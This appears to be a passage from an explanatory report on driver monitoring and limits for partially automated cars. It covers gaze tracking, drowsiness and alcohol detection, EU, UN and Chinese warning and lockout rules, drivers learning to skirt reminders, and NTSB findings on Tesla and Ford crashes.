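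A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found a similar gap between looking and acting. Drivers using hands-off automation made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than people driving manually, and with less time left before a collision, but they were not clearly slower to look at the hazard. The only significant difference in how soon drivers first looked involved a pedestrian who never stepped into the road, and the researchers suspected this was due to chance.

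People are more likely to miss hazards in a short glance when hazards are rare. The NTSB cites laboratory work in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, people could spot hazards with 80% accuracy from clips of 0.45 seconds or less. When only 1% of the clips contained one, they missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. A driver on a quiet highway at night is much closer to the 1% condition, and the San Antonio driver's forward glances, at 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, were about as short as the clips.

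The automation's own mistakes can be even harder to spot, because they can happen without anything appearing on the road. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, another simulator study, concluded that drivers are generally unsuited to supervising partial automation if they have to notice for themselves that the car is not doing what it should. It recommended that the car warn of a possible failure before entering a bend, and at least 1.74 seconds ahead, the study's upper figure for how long drivers took to steer.

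Gaze is much better evidence of inattention than of attention. A driver who has looked at a screen for five seconds is certainly not watching the road, but one who has looked at the windshield for that long may be watching the road, daydreaming, or waiting for the car to brake.

### Sleepiness and alcohol

The same camera can measure how far the eyelids are open, but a single image cannot reliably show whether a driver is drowsy. In the image saved in San Antonio, the driver's left eye looks closed and his right eye half open, but the gaze data show that he was then looking at the central screen, and eyelids drop when people look down. The NTSB found no sign that he was tired.

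Euro NCAP counts closing the eyes for one to two seconds as a microsleep and for three seconds or more as sleep. In three seconds, a car at 70 mph travels more than 300 feet. Detecting drowsiness before the eyes close is harder, because people differ in how they normally blink and steer. Euro NCAP allows a system up to ten minutes at the start of each journey to learn what is normal for the driver. It then expects the system to detect drowsiness by the time the driver would score above 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (very alert) to 9 (fighting sleep).

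A drunk driver's gaze can look normal. In the Philadelphia crash, the software checked only whether the driver's eyes were open and pointed forward, and they were. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against Pennsylvania's legal standard of 0.08. It started from a hospital measurement of 0.126 grams per decilitre in her blood serum, taken about three and a half hours after the crash. It divided this by 1.2 to convert it to whole blood, then added back what her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 grams per decilitre an hour.

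Neither ratings nor regulation yet put much pressure on carmakers to detect drunk drivers. Euro NCAP assigns 2 of its 25 driver-monitoring points to impairment from alcohol or drugs. A 2021 US law gave the government until November 2024 to require technology to prevent impaired driving in new cars. NHTSA asked for comments in January 2024 and received more than 18,000. It still had not set a date for a proposed rule when the NTSB published its report in March 2026. The NTSB repeated an earlier recommendation that NHTSA require systems that can stop or limit the car when the driver is drunk.

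### Distraction warnings become law in Europe

The European Union now requires a distraction-warning system in every new car, van, truck and bus. The *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) sets the technical requirements. They have applied to new models since 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles since 7 July 2026, according to Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU law. The systems must work during manual driving as well as partial automation.

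The rule divides the driver's surroundings into three areas. Captain Compliance's *ADDW Systems Explained* describes area 1 as places a driver rarely needs to look, such as the roof lining; area 2 as the windshield and windows; and area 3 as the dashboard, centre console and gear shift. Only a long look at area 3 has to trigger a warning. *Understanding Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, by Seeing Machines, a maker of driver-monitoring technology, gives the limits as six seconds at speeds from 20 km/h and 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h. The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both.

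This is stricter than Ford's five seconds, but it still limits only continuous gaze. If the San Antonio driver's two long glances were at the central screen, the EU rule would have required each warning at least a second and a half earlier. It would not have required a warning for the short glances that followed, or in Philadelphia, where the driver's gaze fell in area 2.

The approach is spreading beyond the EU. In March 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted Regulation 183, which follows the EU text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025). The United States does not apply these UN regulations and has no equivalent requirement.

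In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE to write performance standards for driver monitoring together. In 2025 NHTSA told investigators that SAE had shown little interest and that NHTSA had enough expertise to develop standards alone. NHTSA presented early research results that November. The NTSB then replaced its 2020 request with a more specific one.

On 14 April 2026 the NTSB (2026) wrote to NHTSA and Ford with the new recommendations. It asked NHTSA to require, and Ford to build, monitoring that does three things:

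- warns about short glances that accumulate over a prolonged period
- distinguishes a look at the road from a look at an object in front of it, such as a phone
- times its first and later alerts so that drivers spend as little time as possible looking away

The first would address the pattern in San Antonio and the second the phone in Philadelphia. The letters don't specify the thresholds, including how long a driver must look ahead before the count restarts. They request a reply within 90 days, by mid-July 2026. The recommendation to Ford covers new vehicles, so it would not change the Mach-Es already on the road.

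### The privacy objection

Gaze tracking requires a camera to film the driver's face for as long as the system is on. Many people consider their car a private space. Insurers, employers or courts could also take an interest in a record of where the driver was looking.

The strength of the objection depends on what happens to the data. Software can work out where the driver is looking and then discard the image, since a warning does not require the car to store or send anything. The EU's Regulation 2019/2144, the parent law for the distraction rule, requires the system to keep only the data it needs, delete them straight after processing and make none available to third parties.

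Ford's system keeps more, including several seconds of gaze data and one image of the driver after a crash severe enough to trigger the airbag module. Ford also collects data wirelessly from a random selection of cars, including the time, the speed, whether the driver's eyes were on the road and whether the car issued an alert. Drivers must agree to share data before first using BlueCruise, but owners can opt out later and keep the feature. Ford removes identifying details for its own analysis, but it can link the data to a particular car for an investigation, as it did after these crashes.

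Investigators have good reason to want such records. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to make cars with partial automation record driver alerts and faults in the monitoring system. The requested data does not include images, which makes privacy easier to protect, but a log of alerts would not have exposed the problem in Philadelphia. The car gave no alert in the last 26 seconds, and investigators suspected that a phone was involved because of the one image the camera had saved.

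## Warnings, slow-downs and lockouts

When the monitoring software classifies a driver as inattentive, most cars respond in stages. Carmakers usually begin with a mild warning because it annoys people less and is unlikely to startle them into swerving or braking hard (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*). Later warnings add sound or vibration because a driver who is looking elsewhere won't see a message on a display. If the warnings fail, many cars slow down, and some then lock the driver out of the automation for a while.

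### From a message to a stopped car

Ford's warning sequence for hands-free driving, described earlier, starts after the driver looks away for five seconds and ends with the car braking. According to the NTSB, the car slows to 10 km/h (6.2 mph) if its sensors detect lane lines and no vehicle ahead, and stops if they don't detect the lines. In the hands-required mode, a separate series of warnings begins after 15 seconds without torque on the wheel.

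Slowing down puts pressure on a driver who is ignoring the warnings, and it reduces the force of any crash if the driver is asleep or ill. Most systems keep steering during the slow-down because the driver may not be. But a car that is moving very slowly or stopped on a highway is a hazard to other traffic. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, the two Fords hit vehicles that were stationary in a traffic lane. Some cars place an emergency call as they slow, to shorten the time they spend exposed to traffic.

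The rules that apply in Europe set a deadline for each stage. They come from *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules. The regulation covers Level 2 systems under the name "driver control assistance systems". It has separate sequences for eyes and hands, both of which apply above 10 km/h. The times below run from the moment the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel.

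| Stage | Eyes off the road | Distance covered at 70 mph | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 s | 510 ft | 5 s |
| Stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 820 ft | 15 s |
| Instruction to take over the driving at once | 13 s | 1,330 ft | none required |
| Car begins an emergency stop | 18 s | 1,850 ft | 25 s |

These are upper limits, so a carmaker can escalate faster or skip stages. Each hands-off time can be five seconds longer if the system confirms that the driver is still watching the road. A driver who looks away and never looks back could travel about a third of a mile before the car has to start slowing. Only the first warning therefore comes early enough to help with a hazard already in view.

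The car may not start a lane change or any other manoeuvre while it is warning the driver about disengagement, and it may not leave its lane while it temporarily can't read the driver's gaze. UNECE also addresses part of the stopped-car problem. If a system can propose lane changes for the driver to confirm, its emergency stop on a highway must be able to move the car to a slower lane or the emergency lane, where possible and safe.

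In January 2026 a UNECE working party endorsed amendments that would allow hands-off driving on motorways and let the car overtake without the driver's confirmation. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026) that the main safeguard is a check that the driver is looking ahead, which does not show that the driver is ready to act. According to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group answered that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the last. Norway welcomed the improved driver monitoring but thought hands-off driving might bring these systems too close to full automation. The working party sent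 the amendments on for a vote in June 2026.

China's own standard takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers systems that keep to one lane, systems that can use several, and systems that follow a navigation route (Caixin, *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving*, 2026). The draft submitted for approval requires the car to check continuously for hands off the wheel and for eyes off the road, and to issue graded warnings at set times (Gasgoo, *Draft for approval of mandatory national standard for safety requirements*). Li (2026), in *China mandates safety rules for driver-assist systems as adoption hits 70%*, describes the final rules as stricter than international ones.

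An earlier Chinese draft, from September 2025, also barred the system from taking over the steering while the driver's hands were off the wheel, as Yicai Global's *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation* reported. This is nearly the opposite of the UN's plan for motorways. The draft followed a March 2025 crash that killed the driver and two passengers of a Xiaomi SU7 and raised public doubts about how companies advertised assisted driving.

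### Taking the automation away

A lockout prevents a driver who has just ignored several warnings from going straight back to the automation, and it gives the driver a reason to respond sooner next time. Regular users find reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts much more unpleasant, according to survey research that Mueller and colleagues cite.

The UN and Chinese rules differ in what triggers a lockout. UNECE requires one no later than the second time the car begins an emergency stop because the driver is unresponsive, and it lasts until the driver next restarts the car. News18a reports that the Chinese approval draft requires one after the first such stop, or if the driver exceeds a set number of hands-off or eyes-off lapses. Under the Chinese draft, a driver who always responds to the second or third warning could therefore still be locked out, which the UN rule never requires.

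The length of a lockout also matters. One that lasts until the end of the trip barely inconveniences a driver two minutes from home, but it inconveniences a driver starting a long journey much more. The 2025 Chinese draft set a minimum of 30 minutes, and the approval draft refers to a specified duration.

In the Teslas that Mueller and colleagues studied, a driver who ignored every warning lost Autopilot for the rest of the drive. Tesla added a one-week suspension as part of its December 2023 recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) explains that a driver gets a "strike" after letting a warning escalate or receiving frequent warnings for inattention, although other conditions may also have to be met. Enough strikes result in a "strikeout" and the suspension. NHTSA gives the number as three or five, depending on whether the cabin camera is available, and elsewhere as three.

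Both penalties create safety risks. A tired driver who loses lane centering still has to get home, now without help staying in the lane. A lockout can also penalize an attentive driver whom the sensor misread.

Whether a penalty deters anyone depends on how likely it is, how soon it comes and how much it hurts. A simple model multiplies the three:

expected cost = chance of the penalty × loss × weight for delay

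The weight is 1 for an immediate penalty and less for a later one. Suppose a commuter values a minute on the phone at 50 cents and the use of the automation at $4 an hour. A lockout with half an hour of driving left then costs $2. If the commuter uses the automation for five hours a week, a week's suspension costs $20, or about $6.67 for each of three strikes. The suspension may be weeks away, so the commuter gives it a weight of 0.5. The chances of detection are also invented.

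| Penalty | Chance per phone session | Loss | Weight for delay | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockout for the rest of the trip | 40% | $2.00 | 1 | $0.80 |
| One strike towards a one-week suspension | 5% | $6.67 | 0.5 | $0.17 |
| One strike towards a two-week suspension | 5% | $13.33 | 0.5 | $0.33 |
| One strike towards a one-week suspension, with better detection | 20% | $6.67 | 0.5 | $0.67 |

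The lockout deters this commuter, because 80 cents is more than the phone session is worth. The suspension costs ten times as much but does not deter the commuter, even if its length is doubled. Raising the chance of detection from 5% to 20% would make it a deterrent. A four-week suspension would have the same effect in this calculation, but it would also quadruple the harm to every attentive driver who received strikes by mistake, while a more accurate sensor would not.

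A driver can also defeat a penalty without tampering with anything, by learning to look up or touch the wheel just before the warnings escalate. Drivers do learn this kind of timing. If the commuter in the model did, the chance of a lockout might fall from 40% to 2%, and its expected cost from 80 cents to 4 cents.

### What drivers learn from reminders

Mueller and colleagues, from the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month while cameras recorded their hands, eyes and activities. The software dated from 2021 and 2022, before the suspension rule, and checked only for torque on the steering wheel.

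The first reminder was silent and showed a small icon of hands on a wheel, a text instruction and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver did nothing for up to about 15 seconds, the car added one tone, then two, and then a continuous tone as it slowed and locked the driver out.

Over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the drivers triggered 3,858 alerts, about one every 3.2 miles. Nearly all (98%) ended at the silent stage, after three seconds on average. Another 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

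The figure of 3.2 miles does not measure how often people misused the system, because in about half of the first-stage alerts with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but had not moved it enough. The figure also averages over drivers who received widely varying numbers of alerts, with a mean of 276 each.

Behaviour changed over the month. The estimates below come from the researchers' statistical models, which allow for differences between drivers.

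| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage alert | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |

Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last. On these numbers alone, the reminders look like a success, because drivers increasingly responded before the car escalated its warnings, and the longest lapses became rarer.

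The video data are less encouraging. In the ten seconds before and after a first-stage alert, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from the first week to the fourth. Time spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by nine points, as did time spent on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers who let go of the wheel after an alert did so about a second sooner in the fourth week than in the first. But drivers whose hands were off the wheel when an alert began took about 2.8 seconds to put one back at both the start and end of the month.

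Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in week 1 but only 43% in week 4. Multiplying those shares by the alert rates suggests that alerts to drivers with a hand on the wheel fell from roughly 210 to 140 per 1,000 miles, while alerts to drivers with both hands off rose from roughly 50 to 190. The increase in alerts therefore came from drivers letting go of the wheel, not from the sensor misreading a light grip more often.

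So drivers learned to respond to the car's requests for torque on the steering wheel quickly enough to avoid the penalties, but they supervised the car less than before around each request. The IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) quotes Mueller as saying that escalating reminders are very effective at changing behaviour, but that better safeguards are needed to turn that change into more attentive driving.

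It is hard to tell whether the drivers were safer by the end of the month. Longer lapses carry a higher risk of crashing, so replacing a few long ones with many short ones could be an improvement. But if the lapses come often enough, the moments of attention between them are of little use. Mueller and colleagues analysed behaviour only around the alerts, so they could not measure how attention changed over whole trips. They also had no usable gaze data for about a third of the first-stage alerts, and their volunteers were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as the automation.

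The visual reminders to watch the road also drew some of drivers' attention to the central screen. Before a first-stage alert, drivers spent 77% of the time looking at the road and 12% looking at the screen. During the alert, they spent 56% of the time looking at the road and 32% looking at the screen.

Some drivers seem not to have noticed or understood the warnings. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video of the hands, the driver was already touching the wheel when the first alert began, and may have assumed that this was enough. Three of the four people who were locked out then tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same drive, two of them within two seconds. A penalty that people don't understand can still stop them from using the automation, but it is unlikely to deter them from misusing it.

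Volvo drivers also became less attentive. The IIHS and the same university lent 29 volunteers a 2017 Volvo S90, whose Pilot Assist system required hands on the wheel, for four weeks. The volunteers ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the automation on than off. Volvo improved the lane centering and later the attention reminders during the project, so the researchers compared three groups. The first two were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third, which had the newer reminders, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month.

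This does not show that the newer reminders failed, because the researchers had recruited frequent highway drivers for the third group and could not attribute the differences between groups to the software. The IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier study of the same system, in which the chance of a driver showing signs of disengagement more than doubled over a month, so the habit is evidently not confined to Tesla owners.

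Mueller and colleagues suggest that the warning sequence should take account of earlier events on the trip, such as how many alerts the driver has had, how far they escalated and what the driver did afterwards. The next warning could then come sooner or start at a higher level. Tesla's strikes do some of this, since frequent warnings can count against a driver who answers every one. The Chinese limit on lapses works similarly. Both close a gap in the older Tesla software, which let a driver trigger the first reminder any number of times without consequence. Mueller and colleagues also think earlier and faster warnings might leave drivers less time for other activities, but they have not tested this.

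### Recommending automation to a drowsy driver

In 2025 Tesla introduced a message that instead suggested Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more capable Level 2 system, to drowsy drivers. It read "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", according to WIRED reporting quoted in *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026). That press release, from the office of US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, summarises a letter he sent to the transport secretary. A second message suggested FSD to drivers who had drifted out of their lane.

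Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, had already written to Tesla that the feature could promote FSD to people too drowsy or impaired to supervise it. That contradicted Tesla's manuals, which tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. She also thought the feature would encourage overreliance and imply that the car could drive safely without continuous supervision. She asked Tesla whether it still stood by the manuals and requested a response by 30 September 2025. Krishnamoorthi's press release, issued almost a year later, raises the same objection and mentions no reply from Tesla.

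Turning on FSD, as the message suggests, would reduce the immediate danger that a sleepy driver drifts out of the lane, but increase the danger that nobody responds when the system makes a mistake. The driver is the backup for the automation, and in the sleepiness experiment described earlier, supervising an automated car left people sleepier and slower to react than driving by hand. Advice to stop and rest doesn't have this drawback. Krishnamoorthi makes a similar distinction, accepting that a car might reasonably suggest assistance to an alert driver who drifts for a moment.

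Tesla's public statements at the time suggested that drivers would get fewer reminders. Topka cited a statement from 8 August 2025 that an upcoming update would "reduce the need for driver attention", and a promise of fewer "nags" on 10 August. As she describes them, neither statement mentions phones, so they do not show whether Tesla has relaxed its limits on phone use.

Tesla can change these limits remotely. As part of the 2023 recall, it made the monitoring stricter just after a driver switches on Autopilot. It later changed how sensitive that check is and how long it samples the driver's behaviour. NHTSA told Tesla in May 2024 that it would examine the reasons for the change and its effects. A regulator that approves a warning sequence cannot assume that cars will still be using it a few months later.

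### Tampering with the monitoring

Some drivers not only learn the timing but also interfere with the monitoring, by giving a sensor false evidence or keeping it from detecting them. NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026, and some drivers told its reporters that they had evaded the cabin camera. The videos don't show how common this is, because people choose what to post and some of the sleepers may be pretending. But they suggest that the warnings sometimes fail to stop a car whose driver has given up supervising it.

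Penalties do little to deter drivers who deceive the sensor, because these drivers get no warnings and so collect no strikes. In the model above, their chance of being penalized falls to almost zero, so making the penalty harsher achieves very little.

Regulators have therefore put more weight on what the car does when it cannot monitor the driver. UNECE allows a Level 2 system to become active only if it can check for driver disengagement, so a driver who obstructs the sensor loses the automation, which removes much of the reason for obstructing it. This rule does not solve the problem of false evidence, because a deceived sensor can still appear to work. UNECE's requirement that the car monitor both hands and eyes helps with this, since a driver would have to deceive both the wheel sensor and the camera. UNECE also requires carmakers to take effective measures against foreseeable misuse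 and against unauthorised changes to the system's hardware and software.

A system that will not run when its camera cannot see the driver inconveniences honest drivers too, because low sun, a hat or dark glasses can block the camera's view. Letting it run on the wheel sensor alone avoids this but brings back the weaknesses of torque sensing. NHTSA tested Tesla's recall software with the camera unable to see the driver and could not identify any difference from the old software in when the warnings began. Krishnamoorthi has since asked the agency whether it has evaluated Tesla's monitoring under such conditions, and what findings would lead it to treat the monitoring as a safety defect.

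## Restricting where and when the automation works

Carmakers can also prevent the automation from running on roads or in weather it cannot handle, such as thick fog. A driver who deceives the camera to avoid warnings and lockouts is still subject to these limits, because they depend on the car's surroundings.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions the company designed it for, which can include the type of road, location, weather, lighting and range of speeds. The company can state the domain in the owner's manual and trust drivers to stay inside it, or enforce it with software.

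### Delray Beach and a limit that existed only in the manual

Before dawn on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling at 69 mph along US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, where the speed limit was 55 mph. A truck pulled out of a farm driveway and began to cross the highway. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, killing the car's driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), he did not brake or steer to avoid the truck.

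Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that Autopilot was designed for limited-access highways, which traffic joins and leaves only by ramps, and for areas without cross traffic. US 441 did not fit that description, since 34 roads and driveways met the highway over five miles, and security officers at the farm estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles used the farm's entrance every day. But Tesla's software did not restrict Autopilot by type of road, so drivers could use Autopilot anywhere with adequate lane markings.

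Driver monitoring could hardly have helped in this crash. The driver switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and automated steering 2.4 seconds later, so Autopilot was active for only 9.9 seconds. At 69 mph, the car gave its first warning only after about 25 seconds without torque on the wheel. A check on the type of road would have kept automated steering from turning on, when the car was still about 1,000 feet from impact. That might not have saved the driver, who could also have looked away while steering by hand, but it would not have depended on detecting his inattention.

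The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. It listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions as a contributing factor. The car's collision warning and emergency braking provided no backup because Tesla had not designed them to respond to crossing traffic.

### Recommendation H-17-41 and Tesla's objection

The NTSB had already investigated a crash in Williston in which a Tesla on Autopilot also hit a crossing truck. It responded in 2017 with recommendation H-17-41, which asked six carmakers to add safeguards that limit automated systems "to those conditions for which they were designed". The same six companies received H-17-42, the recommendation on sensing driver engagement.

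By January 2020, NTSB had rated five companies' responses acceptable but kept the recommendation open. Tesla had not officially responded, but during the Mountain View investigation it argued that design-domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". Tesla considered Autopilot safe on both divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

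Tesla's argument follows from the division of labour at Level 2, since a driver who watches for every hazard can make up for the system's weaknesses on any road. But drivers do not reliably keep watching, and their attention matters most on roads where the system is weakest. Even a conscientious driver can judge only what is visible. Drivers on US 441 could see the driveways, but they could not tell from the road that the car would not brake for a truck coming out of one.

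The NTSB also asked NHTSA, in Recommendation H-17-38, to develop a way to verify that Level 2 systems have these safeguards. NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to do so and would use its existing powers if it found a trend of safety defects or a system that did not perform as designed. The NTSB rated this response unacceptable. NHTSA's approach avoids setting fixed rules for a technology that changes quickly, but it relies largely on crashes to reveal that a limit is missing. Looking for systems that do not perform as designed is also poorly suited to cases like the Delray Beach crash, where the software allowed what Tesla had programmed it to allow.

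### A test that has to stay true

Software can enforce a design domain by repeatedly testing a set of conditions:

automation may run = approved road AND permitted speed AND working sensors AND attentive driver

All four conditions have to hold, so a perfectly attentive driver cannot compensate for an unsuitable road. The system has to keep checking them after the driver switches it on, because the car may leave the highway or drive into low sun a few minutes later. The designer also has to decide what the car does when a condition no longer holds. It could slow down, switch to a more restricted mode or hand control back to the driver.

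Ford's BlueCruise applies a version of this test. Its hands-free mode has a geofence, a software limit that lets a feature run only in mapped places, which Ford calls Blue Zones. These are limited-access highways with detailed maps and with lane widths and curves within set limits. The rules below come from NTSB's report on the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes.

| Condition | Hands-free mode | Hands-required mode |
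|---|---|---|
| Road | Blue Zone highway | Most roads with suitable lane markings |
| Highest cruising speed | 80 mph | 113 mph |
| Lane | Visible markings on both sides, car centred | Visible markings on both sides, car centred |
| Driver | Eyes on the road | Eyes on the road and torque on the wheel |
| Automatic emergency braking | On or off | On or off |
| Speed-limit feature | On or off | On or off |

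The NTSB praised the geofence because it does not rely on drivers to obey an instruction. But the geofence covers only the hands-free mode. On a road like US 441, a driver could still use the hands-required mode if the lane markings were clear enough, and the main extra safeguard would be a check for torque on the steering wheel.

When a driver exceeds the 80 mph limit on hands-free driving, the car only switches to the hands-required mode, which works up to 113 mph. NTSB called 113 mph "clearly excessive", although that limit played no part in either crash. For comparison, Euro NCAP tests how cruise control handles a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 80.8 mph.

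Even 80 mph is well above 65 mph, the speed at which Ford's cruise control stops slowing for vehicles it has never detected moving. Both Fords crashed at speeds between the two. Emergency braking remains available at those speeds, but Ford told investigators it would not expect current systems to recognise a stationary vehicle with enough confidence in conditions like those in the two crashes. BlueCruise therefore allowed hands-free driving at speeds where the driver was the only dependable protection against hitting a stopped car at night.

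Both crashes happened on approved roads, so Ford's geofence worked as intended. The 16 Autopilot crashes at emergency scenes also happened on the kind of road the system was intended for. Restricting automation to such roads removes most crossing traffic, but people still stop on highways because of breakdowns, crashes and road works.

### What BlueCruise left out of the test

The work zone in Philadelphia had a lower speed limit, narrower lanes and little room on the shoulders. A lane closure or narrowing typically ends hands-free driving, but these lanes were still wide enough for it to continue. BlueCruise did not lower its permitted speed or warn an inattentive driver any sooner. The NTSB noted that a system could do both when the road becomes more demanding, which would be less disruptive than switching off in every work zone.

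Ford's optional Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control could have slowed the car. It reads speed limits from the map and road signs, but drivers can set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, so even with the feature on, the Ford could have travelled through the 45 mph work zone at 65 mph.

A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so the Ford would have had about four-fifths as much energy at 65 mph as it had at 72.4 mph, and less than two-fifths as much at 45 mph. NTSB concluded that at 45 mph, the collision warning and emergency braking would also have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the impact.

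Investigators had to infer whether the speed-limit feature was on, because Ford's systems recorded neither its status nor the limit it had detected. The map gave the limit as 55 mph, while the signs in the work zone showed 45 mph. When the two disagree, Ford's software uses the camera's reading of the signs. NTSB reasoned that the feature must have been off, because the Ford was going 72 mph and the feature allows at most 20 mph above the limit. That is probably right, since the signs were clearly visible, but it depends on the camera having read them. If the software had used the map's limit instead, the feature would have allowed up to 75 mph, so the Ford could have been going 72 mph with it on.

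A driver can also switch off automatic emergency braking after starting the car and still use BlueCruise, though the braking comes back on the next time the car starts. Neither driver had switched it off, but NTSB objected that the option removes a layer of protection when the driver may be paying less attention.

In recommendation H-26-6, the NTSB asks Ford to change BlueCruise in new vehicles so that emergency braking must be on and the speed-limit feature allows less speeding, taking account of traffic and road complexity. In H-26-1, it asks the US Department of Transportation for industry-wide guidelines, including maximum speeds based on what all of a car's safety systems can handle together. The department has issued four versions of an automated-vehicle policy since 2016, but according to the NTSB they cover only Levels 3 to 5.

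### When the weather changes but the road does not

A map can show a car where an approved highway ends several miles ahead, but not that the sun will blind the cameras after the next bend. To enforce a limit on visibility, the car has to detect that visibility has become too poor and warn the driver in time to respond.

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can detect when it can't see the road well enough and warn the driver in time. FSD sees the road only through cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras'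 view, gave no alert until immediately before impact, or both. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The car cannot wait for a hazard to appear before it warns about poor visibility, because poor visibility may be hiding the hazard. It has to assess its own cameras, and it has limited time to do so. The distance it needs is roughly

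distance needed = speed × (time to detect the problem + time to alert the driver + driver's response time) + braking distance

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 mph, or 88 feet per second. A driver who takes two seconds to respond covers 176 feet before braking, and hard braking takes about another 150 feet. If low sun blinds the cameras 500 feet from a stopped car, the software has about two seconds to detect the problem and issue an alert. A slower response from the driver or a wet road would use up that time.

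NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for most of the terms in this calculation. It asks how long the software takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how soon an alert follows, and how long after the alert the system switches off. It also asks whether the car slows down before handing over control, and which conditions the software cannot recognise. The investigation excludes rain and darkness that wipers and headlights can deal with.

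The form of the alert matters too. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons and any safety testing behind the change. The agency said that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene. A driver can usually see fog or glare, but cannot directly tell how much it affects the cameras.

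Tesla may have had good reasons to make the alert less prominent. Software that reacted to every patch of sunlight would constantly raise false alarms and might brake needlessly. NHTSA therefore requested counts of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms for two versions of the visibility software, along with any trade-offs Tesla observed when it tried to reduce false braking.

Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced a new way of processing camera data that it says eliminates the glare problem. When NHTSA published its summary in March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had released that improvement or which cars had it.

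We can't tell from nine crashes how often FSD fails to detect poor visibility, because nobody has counted the trips on which it detected the problem or the driver coped. The true number of crashes may also be higher, since NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. The agency has not concluded that the system is defective. In March it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which TTNews reported could become the basis for seeking a recall. Tesla's reply to the July letter was due on 12 August. The investigation was still open in September, when Raja Krishnamoorthi's office said it covered about 3.2 million cars.

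### The case for firm limits, and what they cost

A software limit applies to every driver, including those who have never opened the manual. It also applies from the first second, which would have mattered at Delray Beach. Ford lets drivers take responsibility for exceeding the speed limit, but the NTSB argues that they can weigh the risk properly only if they know how badly emergency braking performs at night against stationary vehicles. The NTSB does not consider expecting drivers to know this an effective strategy.

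One objection is that maps go out of date. In Philadelphia, the map's speed limit was 10 mph too high for the work zone. An old map could also allow the automation to run on a road whose layout has changed, or block it on a suitable new highway. Cameras can correct some of these errors by reading signs and lane markings, but they are less reliable in bad weather.

Hard limits can also cause sudden handovers. If the automation stops the moment a condition fails, it may return control to a driver who has been looking elsewhere, which is riskier in poor visibility. The end of a geofence is easier to manage because the car can track its position and warn the driver well in advance. When a condition changes without warning, it is safer for the car to alert the driver and slow down while still steering than to switch off the automation at once.

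Limits make the system less useful as well. A driver on a quiet, well-marked rural road may see no reason for the system to be unavailable, and each extra condition adds another check that can block it by mistake. If each of the four checks in the test above wrongly failed once every 200 miles, always at different moments, an attentive driver on a suitable road would be interrupted every 50 miles. But the driver would mainly lose convenience, since the IIHS has found no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. Separate features such as emergency braking can stay on while the driver steers.

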